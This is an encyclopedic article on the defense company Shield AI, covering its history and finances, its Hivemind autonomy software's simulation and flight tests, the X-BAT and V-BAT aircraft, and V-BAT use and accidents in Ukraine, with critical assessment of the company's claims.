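# Shield AI: its Hivemind autonomy software and the debate over autonomous weapons

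## How Shield AI was founded, funded and led

Shield AI is an American defense company based in San Diego that makes software for flying military aircraft without a remote pilot, a GPS signal or a radio link. Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, founded it in 2015 with his brother Ryan Tseng and the engineer Andrew Reiter. The company uses the software, called Hivemind, on its own aircraft and licenses it to governments and other manufacturers. The aircraft it sells today is the V-BAT, a surveillance drone that takes off and lands vertically and flies for about 12 hours. It is also developing the X-BAT, a much larger, jet-powered aircraft.

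The company calls Hivemind an AI pilot. According to *Shield AI took its drones from the 'Batcave' to the battlefield* (Mathews, 2025), the software uses data from infrared cameras, radar and other sensors to build a model of the surroundings, then plans a route, avoids threats and carries out the mission. These functions don't determine who chooses what to attack. An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. In Ukraine, a V-BAT may fly itself and spot a missile launcher, but Ukrainian troops decide whether to fire a rocket at it. The distinction is harder to see with a one-way attack drone, which destroys itself by striking its target, because flying into the target is how it attacks. Hivemind also flies some of these drones, Brandon Tseng said in *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft* (2026), an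 interview with the website War on the Rocks.

### The first one through the door

The founding story comes mostly from the brothers, above all from CSIS's *Shield AI’s Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025), an interview transcript from a Washington think tank. Ryan had sold a wireless-charging startup to Qualcomm. Brandon, on his way to business school after seven years in the Navy, wanted to use the technology behind self-driving cars to protect soldiers and civilians. Ryan thought this was an amazing mission but "a dumb business", and told his brother to ask a hundred strangers how real the problem was. Ryan went along to the meetings. He changed his mind when he learned that the first SEAL to enter a building doesn't know whether gunmen or harmless people are behind the door.

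Brandon Tseng recalls that the founders met 30 investors in Silicon Valley in August 2015 and all of them refused. The only offer Ryan could find was for $5 million, on condition that the company drop its military mission. Reiter, who had quit his job on Ryan's assurance that the money would come, said he would rather go out of business than accept, and the founders turned the offer down. The next year they met 25 more investors, two of whom agreed to invest, and the company took $800,000 with no such condition.

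Shield AI's first customer was the Defense Innovation Unit, an office the Pentagon had just set up to help startups sell to the military. The unit's website listed no address, so Brandon worked out the location from a photograph and tried to walk in. Staff sent him home, but the unit awarded the company a contract in 2016.

The product was a quadcopter called Nova, which enters a building ahead of the soldiers and sends photographs and a map to them outside. GPS signals are too weak to rely on inside concrete walls, so the drone has to work out its position from what it can sense. Nova used lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their return from walls and furniture. In a profile for the investment research firm Contrary Research, Wang lists the jobs that Hivemind's algorithms do with such data: mapping, state estimation (working out the aircraft's own position and motion)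 and planning. In systems of this kind, the software lines up each new scan with earlier ones and uses the shift between them to calculate how far the drone has moved. It then uses that position to add newly seen walls to the map, and plots a path toward unmapped space. Small errors build up because each position estimate depends on the last, and the software usually corrects them by recognizing places the drone has already passed.

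American forces began using Nova in the Middle East in 2018. Mathews reports that Israeli forces used it in October 2023 to explore Hamas's tunnels under Gaza. The company has since discontinued Nova.

### From quadcopters to larger aircraft

Shield AI always meant Nova to be a first step. Ryan Tseng told CSIS that the plan was to climb "the aviation food chain" by building the software on quadcopters, then moving it to progressively bigger aircraft. The company began as three people in a garage, who could not expect anyone to lend them a jet. Flying inside buildings turned out to be good practice for flying a jet under electronic warfare, the jamming or faking of radio signals, because neither GPS nor communications can be relied on in either setting. Shield AI also had a commercial reason to move to bigger aircraft, since the Pentagon's budget for quadcopters is fairly small.

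In 2021, Shield AI bought two companies that had technology it lacked. (Ryan Tseng dated the purchases to 2020 in the interview.) Martin UAV, a Texas manufacturer, brought the V-BAT, and Heron Systems brought software that had beaten a human fighter pilot in simulated dogfights. Brandon Tseng now estimates that about 90 percent of the company's work carries over from one vehicle to the next, but he does not explain how he counts. Although Shield AI owned both the aircraft and the software, the first V-BATs it sent to Ukraine did not have Hivemind on board, and engineers needed about eight months to add it.

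### Silicon Valley and the Pentagon

In 2025, Ryan Tseng included "the Maven thing going on at Google" among the reasons so many investors had refused in 2015, but that happened about three years too late to explain their refusals. Project Maven was a Pentagon program to bring AI into battlefield systems, beginning with the analysis of drone footage. Google's employees protested against their company's part in it in 2018, and Google then decided not to renew the contract.

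His brother's version fits the dates better. In Masters of Scale's *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, a 2026 podcast interview, Brandon Tseng says that defense technology barely existed as a category in 2015: "People couldn't even shun it because no one was talking about it." The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* traces the estrangement between technology companies and the Pentagon to the 1990s, when the Pentagon warned its contractors of deep cuts and young technology companies found far more money in consumer products. Distrust of government over the Iraq war and Edward Snowden's surveillance disclosures later added to it. Indifference seems to have kept money away from companies like Shield AI at least as much as protest did.

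The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led Shield AI's first large funding round in 2017, before the Google protest. Its partner Peter Levine, who joined the board, told a Harvard class that he had just invested in "the dumbest idea yet". He meant this partly as a compliment, since he described Uber and Airbnb the same way. Investors in general became more willing to back defense companies later, as geopolitical tension rose in 2021 and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that Andreessen Horowitz is now putting more than $1 billion into defense technology. Palantir, a data-analysis company, supplies the Pentagon with a system under the Maven name, which a Pentagon official described in March 2026 as deployed across the department.

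### Valuation, revenue and acquisitions

A 2021 funding round valued Shield AI at more than $1 billion. Investors put in $165 million at a $2.3 billion valuation in June 2022, and $200 million at $2.7 billion in October 2023, in a round led by the U.S. Innovation Technology Fund and Riot Ventures. In March 2025, a $240 million round nearly doubled the valuation to $5.3 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Drone Defense Startup Shield AI Lands $5.3 Billion Valuation* (2025) lists among the investors South Korea's Hanwha Aerospace and the American contractor L3Harris, which is also a customer that licenses Hivemind. A $300 million extension later that year raised the valuation to $5.6 billion.

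A year later, Shield AI (2026) announced $1.5 billion of new investment at a valuation of $12.7 billion. The private equity firm Advent International led the round with an investment group from JPMorganChase, and Blackstone's funds added $500 million in preferred equity that pays a fixed return. The latest valuation, $28.8 billion, dates from November 2026 and is conditional. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Shield AI buys radar maker Echodyne for $5.3B at a $28.8B valuation* that the company will receive the $2.5 billion invested at that valuation only if it completes its purchase of Echodyne, which it expects to do in early 2027. Her total of $5.4 billion in equity raised so far appears to include that $2.5 billion.

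Shield AI's revenue is hard to establish because the company is private and publishes no full audited accounts, as the Bundestag lobby register's *Shield AI Financial Statement Note* confirms. In March 2026 the company told Fortune that financial data it had supplied for a profile three months earlier was wrong and came from a different reporting period. The corrected profile gives revenue of about $300 million for 2025, $100 million below target. Shield AI blames the shortfall on customers delaying purchases after a 2024 accident in which a V-BAT injured a Navy serviceman. Sacra's *Shield AI*, a page of investor research, gives the same $300 million figure for the twelve months ending in March 2025.

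The growth figures depend on which year is meant. Mathews (2026), in *Defense startup Shield AI is projecting more than $540 million in revenue*, reported on March 26 that executives expected growth of more than 80 percent in 2026. Two months later the chief executive told employees, in Shield AI's *Scaling What Works, Building What’s Next* (2026), that revenue had doubled in fiscal 2026. That fiscal year was already in its last quarter when the March funding was announced, so both statements most likely describe the year to March 2026, with revenue between $540 million and $600 million. Even at the top of that range, investors in the March round paid about 21 times annual revenue. Brandon Tseng says that "valuations shouldn't run too far ahead of your revenue growth", and thinks there is a real gap between the two across his industry.

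He told Masters of Scale that about two-thirds of revenue came from abroad in the previous year. V-BAT buyers include Japan, Romania and the Netherlands, while Singapore and South Korea license Hivemind. The Indian Army's order includes licenses for Hivemind and the tools to develop software with it. The company has also arranged local production in India with JSW, an industrial group. According to Sacra, JSW's defense arm has committed $90 million to a factory in Hyderabad that would build V-BATs for India and for export. Until that factory opens, V-BATs come from a plant outside Dallas with a stated output of 200 a year.

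Shield AI has also kept buying other companies. It agreed to buy Sentient Vision Systems, an Australian company that was already helping to upgrade its drones (Beltran, 2024, *$2.8 billion startup cofounded by Navy SEAL to buy Australian firm*). Sentient's software detects small objects in camera footage, a task closer to finding targets than to flying. In June 2026, Shield AI completed its purchase of Aechelon Technology, whose simulators train military pilots (Shield AI, 2026). Shield AI plans to train Hivemind in Aechelon's simulations before it flies. Aechelon also sells to other developers of autonomous systems, and Brandon Tseng told Fortune that its platform would stay open to them.

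Echodyne is by far Shield AI's largest purchase and a different sort of business. Shield AI announced the deal in *Shield to acquire Echodyne in a transaction valued at $5.3 billion* (2026). Of that price, $4.8 billion is due at closing and the rest depends on performance. Echodyne makes compact radars that detect drones, and Shield AI wants to sell them for protecting sports events and other public gatherings. Until now, every end user of Shield AI's products has been a government. Eleven years before the deal, the founders refused $5 million because it came with a demand to go commercial. The company is now buying Echodyne partly to reach civilian customers, while keeping its military ones.

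### A new chief executive

In March 2025 Shield AI named Gary Steele to replace Ryan Tseng as chief executive, and Steele took over in May. He had founded the security software company Proofpoint, which sold for $12.3 billion, and then ran Splunk until Cisco bought it for $28 billion. He aimed for $1 billion in revenue in 2028, with half from Hivemind, up from about 30 percent in the year to March 2025. Ryan Tseng now oversees strategy and acquisitions, and Brandon Tseng remains president.

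The change came less than a year after the Navy accident, but Ryan Tseng denies that the two were connected. He told Mathews that he had doubted whether he was the right person to run a company of 5,000 people and had raised the matter with the board himself. Levine agrees that nobody pushed Tseng out, but Levine sits on the board and his firm is an investor. The company would not disclose how much voting power the brothers keep.

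The workforce grew from about 1,200 in late 2025 to nearly 2,300 in November 2026. In late 2025, 18 percent of employees were veterans, and most of the 30 employees in Kyiv were former Ukrainian soldiers. Steele announced no job cuts in his letter of May 2026, though he wrote of "concentrating on areas where we can execute best", a phrase that often precedes them. Jeans (2026) investigated V-BAT accidents for Reuters in *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a $13 billion Silicon Valley military startup*. One finding, as summarized in eWeek's *Shield AI’s $12.7B Rise Faces Questions Over Drone Crashes, Severed Fingers*, was that the company ignored or fired several employees who had raised concerns.

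### Selling to Washington

Foreign customers often buy the V-BAT outright, but under nearly all its contracts with the US military, Shield AI operates the aircraft itself and supplies surveillance as a service. Ryan Tseng told CSIS that after ten years he was still shocked by how many officials have a say in a purchase. His brother, who works from Washington, has urged Congress to let the Pentagon state the problem it wants solved instead of issuing a detailed specification. That change would suit Shield AI, which develops products first and looks for contracts afterward.

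The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists examined nine other AI contractors and found that their spending on defense-specific lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Shield AI's own spending is better measured by the quarterly reports that federal law requires from registered lobbyists than by that total.

In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of inexpensive drones within two years. It looked like an obvious opportunity for Shield AI, because that many drones need software to coordinate them. When an interviewer at CSIS cited the program as a sign of progress, Ryan Tseng spoke of "positive momentum" but mentioned no Replicator contract for his company.

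Shield AI has won its government work through other programs. Sacra lists Air Force awards of $7.2 million in 2021 and $60 million in 2022, a Coast Guard surveillance contract worth up to $198 million, and a place among the companies competing for up to $800 million in Navy surveillance orders. The last two figures are maximums, and the government may order much less. In June 2026 Shield AI (2026) announced a production contract to supply mission software for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Air Force's program for uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. The Pentagon has also chosen Hivemind for LUCAS, a low-cost one-way attack drone, and this is the company's American work closest to Replicator's purpose. In a demonstration planned for fall 2026, one operator would command a swarm.

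In October 2026 Shield AI (2026) announced its largest recent sum, $150 million for the X-BAT, which the Navy added to an existing "other transaction" agreement, a contract exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. The Pentagon favors such agreements for their speed, but one expert told the Bulletin that they are also ideal for sweetheart deals. In this case the company shares the risk by matching the Navy's $150 million with its own money, as Cook (2026) reports in *Shield AI lands $150M Navy contract to advance AI-piloted fighter jet*. The money will pay for development, including features that would let NATO allies buy the aircraft, and the company does not plan to start production until 2029.

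## Hivemind in simulation and flight tests

Hivemind runs on a computer inside the aircraft, so it can keep working when jamming cuts the link to the ground. In the 2024 TWZ interview *The Revolution Of AI-Enabled Autonomous Piloting With Shield AI’s Brandon Tseng*, Tseng divides the software into perception, which locates the aircraft and detects what surrounds it; cognition, which decides what to do next; and action, which turns the decision into movement.

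### From sensors to flight controls

An aircraft without GPS first has to estimate its own position. Nova did this indoors by matching laser scans, but a V-BAT flies too high above the ground for that. According to MilitaryLeak's *Shield AI Destinus Campaign Achieves Milestone in Collaborative Drone Flight* (2026), the V-BAT uses visual odometry. Visual odometry software picks out distinctive points in one camera image, such as a road junction, finds them again in the next image, and calculates how the camera moved in between. With one camera, a short movement close to the ground can look the same as a long one high above it, so the software also needs altitude or acceleration readings. Errors build up, as they did with Nova, and open sea has few distinctive points to track.

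The perception software adds what it detects to a map. Tseng says it can recognize, for example, a person, a door or a missile system.

The next step is planning the route. Programs usually score each possible path by its length and dangers, then search for the one with the lowest score. If something changes, such as the addition of a no-fly zone, the program updates the scores and searches again. An ordinary autopilot would keep following the route loaded before takeoff.

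Several aircraft running Hivemind can also divide a mission among themselves. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes a test in which Hivemind kept a V-BAT and several Destinus Hornet drones in formation and adapted to new instructions in flight. The V-BAT relayed radio signals for the others. Hivemind can fly one aircraft without communications, but aircraft that share tasks still have to exchange messages, which an enemy can try to jam. Tseng told TWZ that Shield AI was flying 16 or 30 V-BATs together in simulation while preparing to deliver teams of four.

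Finally, Hivemind, much like a human pilot, sends commands to the aircraft's mission systems and its autopilot, which moves the control surfaces. This step needs the most adaptation for a new aircraft, because each type has its own sensors and responds differently to commands. Tseng puts the difficulty somewhere between downloading a phone app and complex surgery.

Shield AI's public descriptions don't fully separate the learned components from the conventional software. Neural networks trained on examples normally handle object recognition in images, and the dogfighting software Shield AI acquired with Heron Systems learned by trial and error. Route planning and flight control can work without any learning. The label "AI pilot" therefore covers both learned and conventional software, and testing one part provides little evidence about the others.

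According to Shield AI's *Hivemind* product page, customers can buy the software in two forms. With Hivemind Solutions, Shield AI's engineers build an AI pilot for the customer's vehicle. With Hivemind Enterprise, the customer's engineers build it using Shield AI's tools and keep the rights to what they make. Honeywell Aerospace chose the second option. *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Hivemind supplied route planning, mission management and communication between aircraft, while Honeywell trained its own model to detect and track targets.

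### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The software that Shield AI acquired with Heron became known through a 2020 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Eight teams wrote programs to fly a simulated F-16 in close-range, one-on-one combat. Heron's agent won the tournament that August, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset to fly his simulated aircraft.

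*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), by the runners-up from Lockheed Martin, describes in detail the rules and the team's own agent. Under these rules, an aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone in front of its own nose, 500 to 3,000 feet away, rather than by firing simulated bullets. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − d) / 2,500, so a target at 500 feet lost health twice as fast as one at 1,750 feet. A fight lasted up to five minutes, and an aircraft lost if its health ran out or it dropped below 1,000 feet.

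Reinforcement learning suits a game like this. The agent observes the state of the fight, chooses an action and receives a reward, and training adjusts its neural network to make rewarded actions more likely. In these trials an agent could set its aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. An untrained agent almost never points its nose at the opponent, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from. Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards, based on expert knowledge of air combat, for behavior that leads toward a shot. They trained three networks with different rewards and a fourth to choose among them as the fight developed. These were Lockheed Martin's design choices, and Heron developed its agent separately.

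The simulation gave every agent a large advantage over a human. It supplied the opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health. A real fighter has to find its opponent with radar, cameras or the pilot's eyes, and can lose track of it. The scoring also counted head-on attacks, which Heron's agent used heavily and could make without risking a life. Air Force training rules forbid such attacks because the aircraft might collide.

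Lockheed Martin's agent also won 5–0, against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. Since two separately built agents achieved the same score, the conditions they shared probably explain much of the result. The trials still showed that a learned program could control a realistic model of an F-16 and outfly experts in it, though they did not test whether it could find the enemy.

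### Flying a real F-16

DARPA next used the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. AI agents first flew it in December 2022. Tseng told TWZ that the pilot "would just push a button" and take his hands off the controls, after which Hivemind flew the maneuvers alone.

He calls the 2022 flights the first autonomous F-16 dogfights in the real world, while the timeline on Shield AI's product page dates the first AI dogfight to 2023. The two dates refer to flights against different opponents. In 2022, a real jet flew against simulated enemies. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, a test DARPA announced the following April.

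Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could take back control, though DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. The agents had to follow training rules that keep aircraft a safe distance apart, so they could not repeat the head-on attacks of 2020. DARPA did not disclose who won. The 2023 test is good evidence that an AI agent can maneuver safely near a crewed fighter, which was the program's purpose, but the public results don't show whether Hivemind fights better than a person.

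Shield AI, EpiSci, PhysicsAI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory all produced agents for DARPA's program. Tseng acknowledges that other providers flew, but says that Shield AI flew first and was the only company chosen for the follow-on work.

### Target drones and simulated enemies

Shield AI then moved to uncrewed jets. IMPO's *Shield AI Achieves Multi-Jet Aircraft Autonomy in Firejet Flight Test* describes a 2024 test in which Hivemind flew two Kratos Firejets together. The Firejet is a small drone that air defense crews normally use for target practice. All the computing took place on the aircraft, which exchanged messages in flight and coordinated their maneuvers.

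The Navy chose another Kratos target, the BQM-177A, for a longer project. On the first flight, in August 2025, Hivemind demonstrated the control laws that translate its decisions into commands for the aircraft, as well as "some autonomy elements", according to a Navy statement quoted by Janes. In December, according to Shield AI (2026), Hivemind flew two BQM-177As off California in a more demanding exercise. The pair had to defend assigned patrol positions against enemy aircraft trying to break through.

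The enemy aircraft were computer-generated, and the F-18 on the defenders' side was also virtual. Engineers call this arrangement live-virtual-constructive testing. A real aircraft is subject to real wind, vibration and control delays while it reacts to opponents that cannot hit it. But software supplies the opponents' positions and behavior, so the exercise may preserve some of the advantages the agents had in AlphaDogfight.

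NAVAIR (2026), the Navy command responsible for naval aircraft, quotes a project leader who called the exercise its first mission by a fully autonomous aircraft out of the remote operator's sight. This is an important step for a test range because the operator can no longer watch the aircraft and correct it by eye.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program buys its aircraft and their mission software separately. Anduril, a defense company and Shield AI competitor, builds one of the aircraft, the YFQ-44A, and has its own autonomy software, Lattice. The Air Force chose Hivemind to fly on Anduril's jet, and they first flew together over the Mojave Desert in February 2026.

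Hivemind flew only part of the sortie. In Anduril's account, carried in ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026), the aircraft took off and flew itself to a designated point before Hivemind came on. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) reports that the aircraft switched to Lattice later in the flight. According to Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026), Hivemind completed every test point needed to demonstrate its integration, including changes to the mission in flight and "initial operational behaviors". The flight was most impressive as a test of interchangeable software, because two competitors' programs controlled the same jet one after the other.

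At the same time, a rival combination of General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software flew for four hours. According to Calibre Defence's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI*, the developers described that flight as semi-autonomous because a ground operator took part.

*Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) dates Hivemind's most advanced test in the program so far to October 26, 2026. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that this was the first time in the program that several of the aircraft flew together and practiced tactics against enemy aircraft beyond visual range. Fighting at that distance depends more on sensors, missiles and timing than on the tight turns of a dogfight, and is closer to how the Air Force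 wants to use these aircraft.

Both manufacturers' aircraft have also fired real air-to-air missiles, Anduril's in July and General Atomics' in November. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that the targets were digital and does not credit Hivemind with either shot. Both aircraft are due to take part in a larger exercise, Emerald Flag, in December.

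The production contract that Shield AI announced in June 2026 leaves the competition open. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six companies that can sell the service mission software over six years. Three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, also won funding for the first of two six-month contests. The Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. Even then, it can buy licenses from any of the six, and it will pay the full license fee only if the software meets its users' needs.

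All six must build to a government-owned standard for connecting mission software to aircraft. The standard makes it easier to install Hivemind on other companies' jets, but also easier for the Air Force to replace it. The Air Force wants more than 150 of the aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, so being the primary supplier could be worth a great deal.

### Three years, 120 days, two weeks

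Shield AI says that it adapts Hivemind to each new aircraft faster than the last. According to Tseng, the F-16 took three years, the Firejet took 120 days, and a one-way attack drone took two engineers less than two weeks.

| Aircraft | Time | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 (X-62A) | 3 years | Fighter maneuvers with a safety pilot aboard | Tseng |
| BQM-177A | 16 months | Two jets defending positions against simulated enemies | NAVAIR |
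| Firejet | 120 days | One type of target jet ready to fly | TWZ |
| Honeywell's multirotor | 6 weeks | First autonomous flight | Terrill |
| One-way attack drone | Under 2 weeks | An AI pilot built and flown | Tseng |

These tasks differ greatly, both in their risks and in what counted as finished. The F-16 carried a person, could reach high speeds near other aircraft, and was Shield AI's first jet. Losing a target drone costs money, and a one-way attack drone is meant to destroy itself, so engineers can accept far more risk and do less checking before they fly. Honeywell's six weeks ended with a multirotor's first autonomous flight. At the public demonstration in July, the aircraft followed a route and avoided a no-fly zone. The team needed three more months before one aircraft could find a target and send a second to deliver a payload there.

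Honeywell's comparison figure of 54 weeks is an estimate of how long the work would have taken without Hivemind, as no second team did the job that way. Six weeks is still quick for engineers who started training on the software in late April, and the project is better evidence than Shield AI's own because people outside Shield AI did most of the work.

The BQM-177A fits the trend least well. It is a target jet from the same manufacturer as the Firejet, and Shield AI worked on it later, yet by the Navy's count the work took 16 months. Much of the difference may come from the harder final mission and the Navy's contracting and safety reviews. But these are part of delivering a military aircraft, so a figure that excludes them understates how long a customer waits.

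Preparing Hivemind to fly the YFQ-44A also took longer than the 13 days between Shield AI's press releases about its selection and the flight. In the first, on February 13, Shield AI (2026) stated that Hivemind was already integrated on the aircraft and in system-level testing. Calibre Defence saw the flight as evidence of a rapid pace because Shield AI had announced its selection only that month, but the work had begun earlier.

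The figures support a modest version of the claim, that reusing planning, communication and testing tools saves work. Measuring the savings fairly would require comparing similar aircraft with the same mission and safety requirements, and timing the work from the same stage.

### How engineers test flight software

For conventional flight software, engineers write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that fulfills it, and test that code. This method is hard to apply to a neural network because its behavior comes from millions of numbers set during training, so engineers can't trace a particular turn to a line of code. Pope and colleagues observed that the autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems in service still relied on fixed rules, which they attributed to a lack of trust in AI.

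Developers build up trust in stages. They run the software through many simulated missions, then connect it to the aircraft's computers on the ground, then fly it within narrow limits on speed, height and maneuver. If the results match the predictions, they widen the limits. A common safeguard is a simpler program that monitors the neural network and takes over before the aircraft crosses a boundary. Engineers can check the simpler program with conventional methods, even if they can't fully predict the network.

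Each flight consists of test points, which are specific actions under specific conditions, such as holding formation at a set speed. Passing one shows that the aircraft performed that action under those conditions on that day. This is strong evidence that the software and aircraft work together, but it gives little information about how often they will fail. Even if a system completes 20 similar flights without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

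The same arithmetic applies to one of Tseng's boldest claims, that Shield AI's fighter pilot software wins 99.9 percent of its engagements. The software would have to win about 3,000 fights in a row to establish that rate. Only simulation can provide that many fights, so the figure depends on how well the simulated opponents fight and what information the software has about them. Tseng did not specify either.

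Combat adds an opponent who is trying to make the software fail. *Beyond the Airframe* (Bradley, 2026), an article for Shield AI by a retired F-16 pilot, opens with the saying that "the enemy gets a vote". A real enemy can jam the sensors, use decoys and change tactics after the first encounter. Test planners can imitate some of this, and unscripted flights against a squadron would test Hivemind much harder than a list of test points. The V-BAT has faced a real enemy in Ukraine, but on surveillance missions, which test navigation under jamming and not air combat.

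### X-BAT

Shield AI's largest bet is the X-BAT, an aircraft designed around Hivemind from the start. Greet (2026) reports in *Shield AI Reveals First Full-Scale Prototype X-BAT VTOL Fighter Drone* that it is about half the size of an F-35 and uses the General Electric F110, an engine that also powers F-16s. Tseng says the engine produces around 29,000 pounds of thrust, compared with roughly 3,000 for the engines in most Collaborative Combat Aircraft. He expects the X-BAT to carry as much in its internal weapons bay as an F-35 and to fly missions without a crewed fighter nearby.

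The X-BAT is designed to operate without runways, which an enemy can find and bomb on the first day of a war. It stands on its tail and takes off straight up. At low speed, too little air flows over its wings and control surfaces to steer it, so a movable nozzle steers it by directing the engine's thrust. After climbing, it tips over into level flight, and it reverses the process to land. Because the engine has to lift the entire aircraft, the X-BAT must weigh less than 29,000 pounds at takeoff, including fuel and weapons.

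The V-BAT also takes off and lands on its tail, and Shield AI is reusing what it learned about guidance and control. But the V-BAT is a small propeller-driven aircraft, and landing a fighter-sized jet this way is far harder. The United States studied the problem in the 1950s with the Ryan X-13, an experimental jet.

Tseng promised the work of fighters and bombers "at a fraction of the total cost", but gave no price in that interview. The announced investment in development is $400 million, combining Navy and company money (Satam, 2026, *X-BAT Accelerating Toward First Flight with New Funding*). The Navy's October contribution and Shield AI's matching sum account for $300 million of it.

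The X-BAT had not flown by early December 2026. Shield AI had first fired the engine with its movable nozzle by July, according to Aviation Week's *ShieldAI Progresses On X‑BAT Build, Tests Amid Europe Push*. It showed the first of two planned prototypes in November, when it still intended to fly before the end of the year, according to Aviation Week's *Shield AI’s X-Bat Moves Toward First Flight*. A month later, Tseng described engine runs in Kansas, to be followed by tethered flights and then free flight in February or March 2027. "The very first flight, I'll be happy to fly two inches off the ground," he says in Newdick and Seck's *X-BAT VTOL “Fighter” Drone Nears First Flight* (2026). The timeline on Shield AI's product page nevertheless lists the X-BAT under 2025 as the "first AI-piloted VTOL fighter jet".

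Shield AI wants an early operational version of the X-BAT in 2029, the year it plans to start production. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Doubles Down On X-BAT VTOL ‘Fighter’ Drone Development*, calls the timeline "extremely ambitious". The company took three years to get its software flying on the F-16, which first flew in 1974. It plans to take about as long to make the X-BAT ready for service, and it expects to change both the hardware and the software during that time.

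## The V-BAT drone in service and its accidents

The V-BAT stands on its tail for takeoff. According to Janes, it is 2.9 meters tall, has a wingspan of 3.8 meters and can carry 18 kilograms. A propeller inside a ring-shaped duct at the bottom lifts it straight up and then drives it in level flight. *Shield AI V-Bat demonstrates vertical rise* (Blenkin, 2026) compares the sound at takeoff to a petrol lawnmower at top revs. The aircraft needs no runway or catapult, so it can work from a field or a small ship. Because the propeller is at the bottom, it is close to anyone who handles the aircraft on the ground.

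Each V-BAT costs about $1 million, and Mathews reports that orders and contracts range from 4 to 300 aircraft. In 2025 Shield AI introduced an upgraded version that has a new engine, carries a larger payload and can take off and land without a person's help.

### Ukraine

Shield AI sent V-BATs to Ukraine early in the war, and they failed. The drones depended on GPS and a radio link to the operator, and jammers could block both. Ryan Tseng told CSIS that the company had suspected the drones weren't ready.

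The company tried again in 2024 with Hivemind on board. Ukrainians had told its engineers that Ukraine's own jammers, which protect against Russian attacks, would block GPS from about 200 feet up. The engineers programmed the V-BAT to take off with GPS and switch to another navigation method at that height. On the first attempt, the drone lost GPS at about two feet. It flew roughly 60 kilometers in the wrong direction while Ukrainians and Shield AI staff chased it with a laptop. They found it circling and landed it in a sunflower field.

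The engineers had misjudged when the aircraft would need its backup. They changed the software within 24 hours, replanned the operation and tried again. Ryan Tseng contrasts this with American programs in which a change to flight software can take a year, and he wants the industry to aim for a day. Ukraine could accept that pace because it was fighting for survival and the aircraft carried no crew. But a one-day change leaves very little time for testing, and Tseng did not say what the team checked before the next flight.

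That flight led to the V-BAT's best-known success. In GovExec's *US-made jam-resistant drones helped Ukrainians cut through Russia EW* (2024), Brandon Tseng says the operators launched the drone from about 40 kilometers behind the front line and flew it 100 kilometers past the line. They found Russian Buk air-defense systems and called in rockets from a HIMARS launcher. Rozouvan (2025), in *Shield AI's V-BAT UAS operational in Ukraine since August 2024*, cites a company representative who also places the Buks about 100 kilometers behind the front.

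Brandon describes the target as 11 Buks, while Ryan describes it as a single asset worth about $100 million, perhaps because one Buk system consists of several vehicles. Still, the mission has better support than most of the company's combat claims, because Mathews reviewed Ukrainian documents that recorded it as a success. The documents also covered a two-day trial of whether seven jammers could bring down a V-BAT.

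Navigation without GPS remains difficult. Ryan Tseng told CSIS that a camera pointed at the ground works in only about one of eight major conditions. It doesn't work in cloud, at night or over the ocean, so developers combine it with other sensors, such as thermal cameras, star cameras and magnetometers.

Shield AI has counted different things in its totals for Ukraine. Shield AI (2025) announced more than 130 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) by April 17, 2025, including flights to train operators. Ryan Tseng said there had been more than 170 by June 9, none with GPS at any point. In December the company told Mathews that V-BATs had carried out more than 35 missions and identified more than 200 Russian targets during 2025.

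A mission can take more than one flight. In April 2025, for example, a V-BAT spent two days searching about 80 kilometers inside Russian-held territory for two headquarters and barracks used by drone operators, then helped destroy them. The 35 missions are therefore probably a better guide to combat use than the 170 sorties. The 200 targets are those the drones found, and Ukrainian forces may have struck far fewer.

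Russia evidently took the V-BAT seriously. That same month, two Shahed attack drones wrecked a hangar in Kyiv where 30 Shield AI employees had been working two weeks earlier. The head of the Ukrainian operation had already moved them because he worried about the attention the V-BAT was attracting.

### The 75 percent hit rate

In these missions the V-BAT finds targets for other weapons. Janes reports that in September 2025 Shield AI began testing it with a Ukrainian one-way attack drone, to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. The company donated four V-BATs for the project and expected the two types of drone to be operational together by the end of 2025.

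Hivemind also flies some attack drones. Ryan Tseng said that munitions using Hivemind hit their targets at least 75 percent of the time in real conflicts, compared with less than 5 percent for GPS-guided munitions under jamming (Trimble 2026, *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*).

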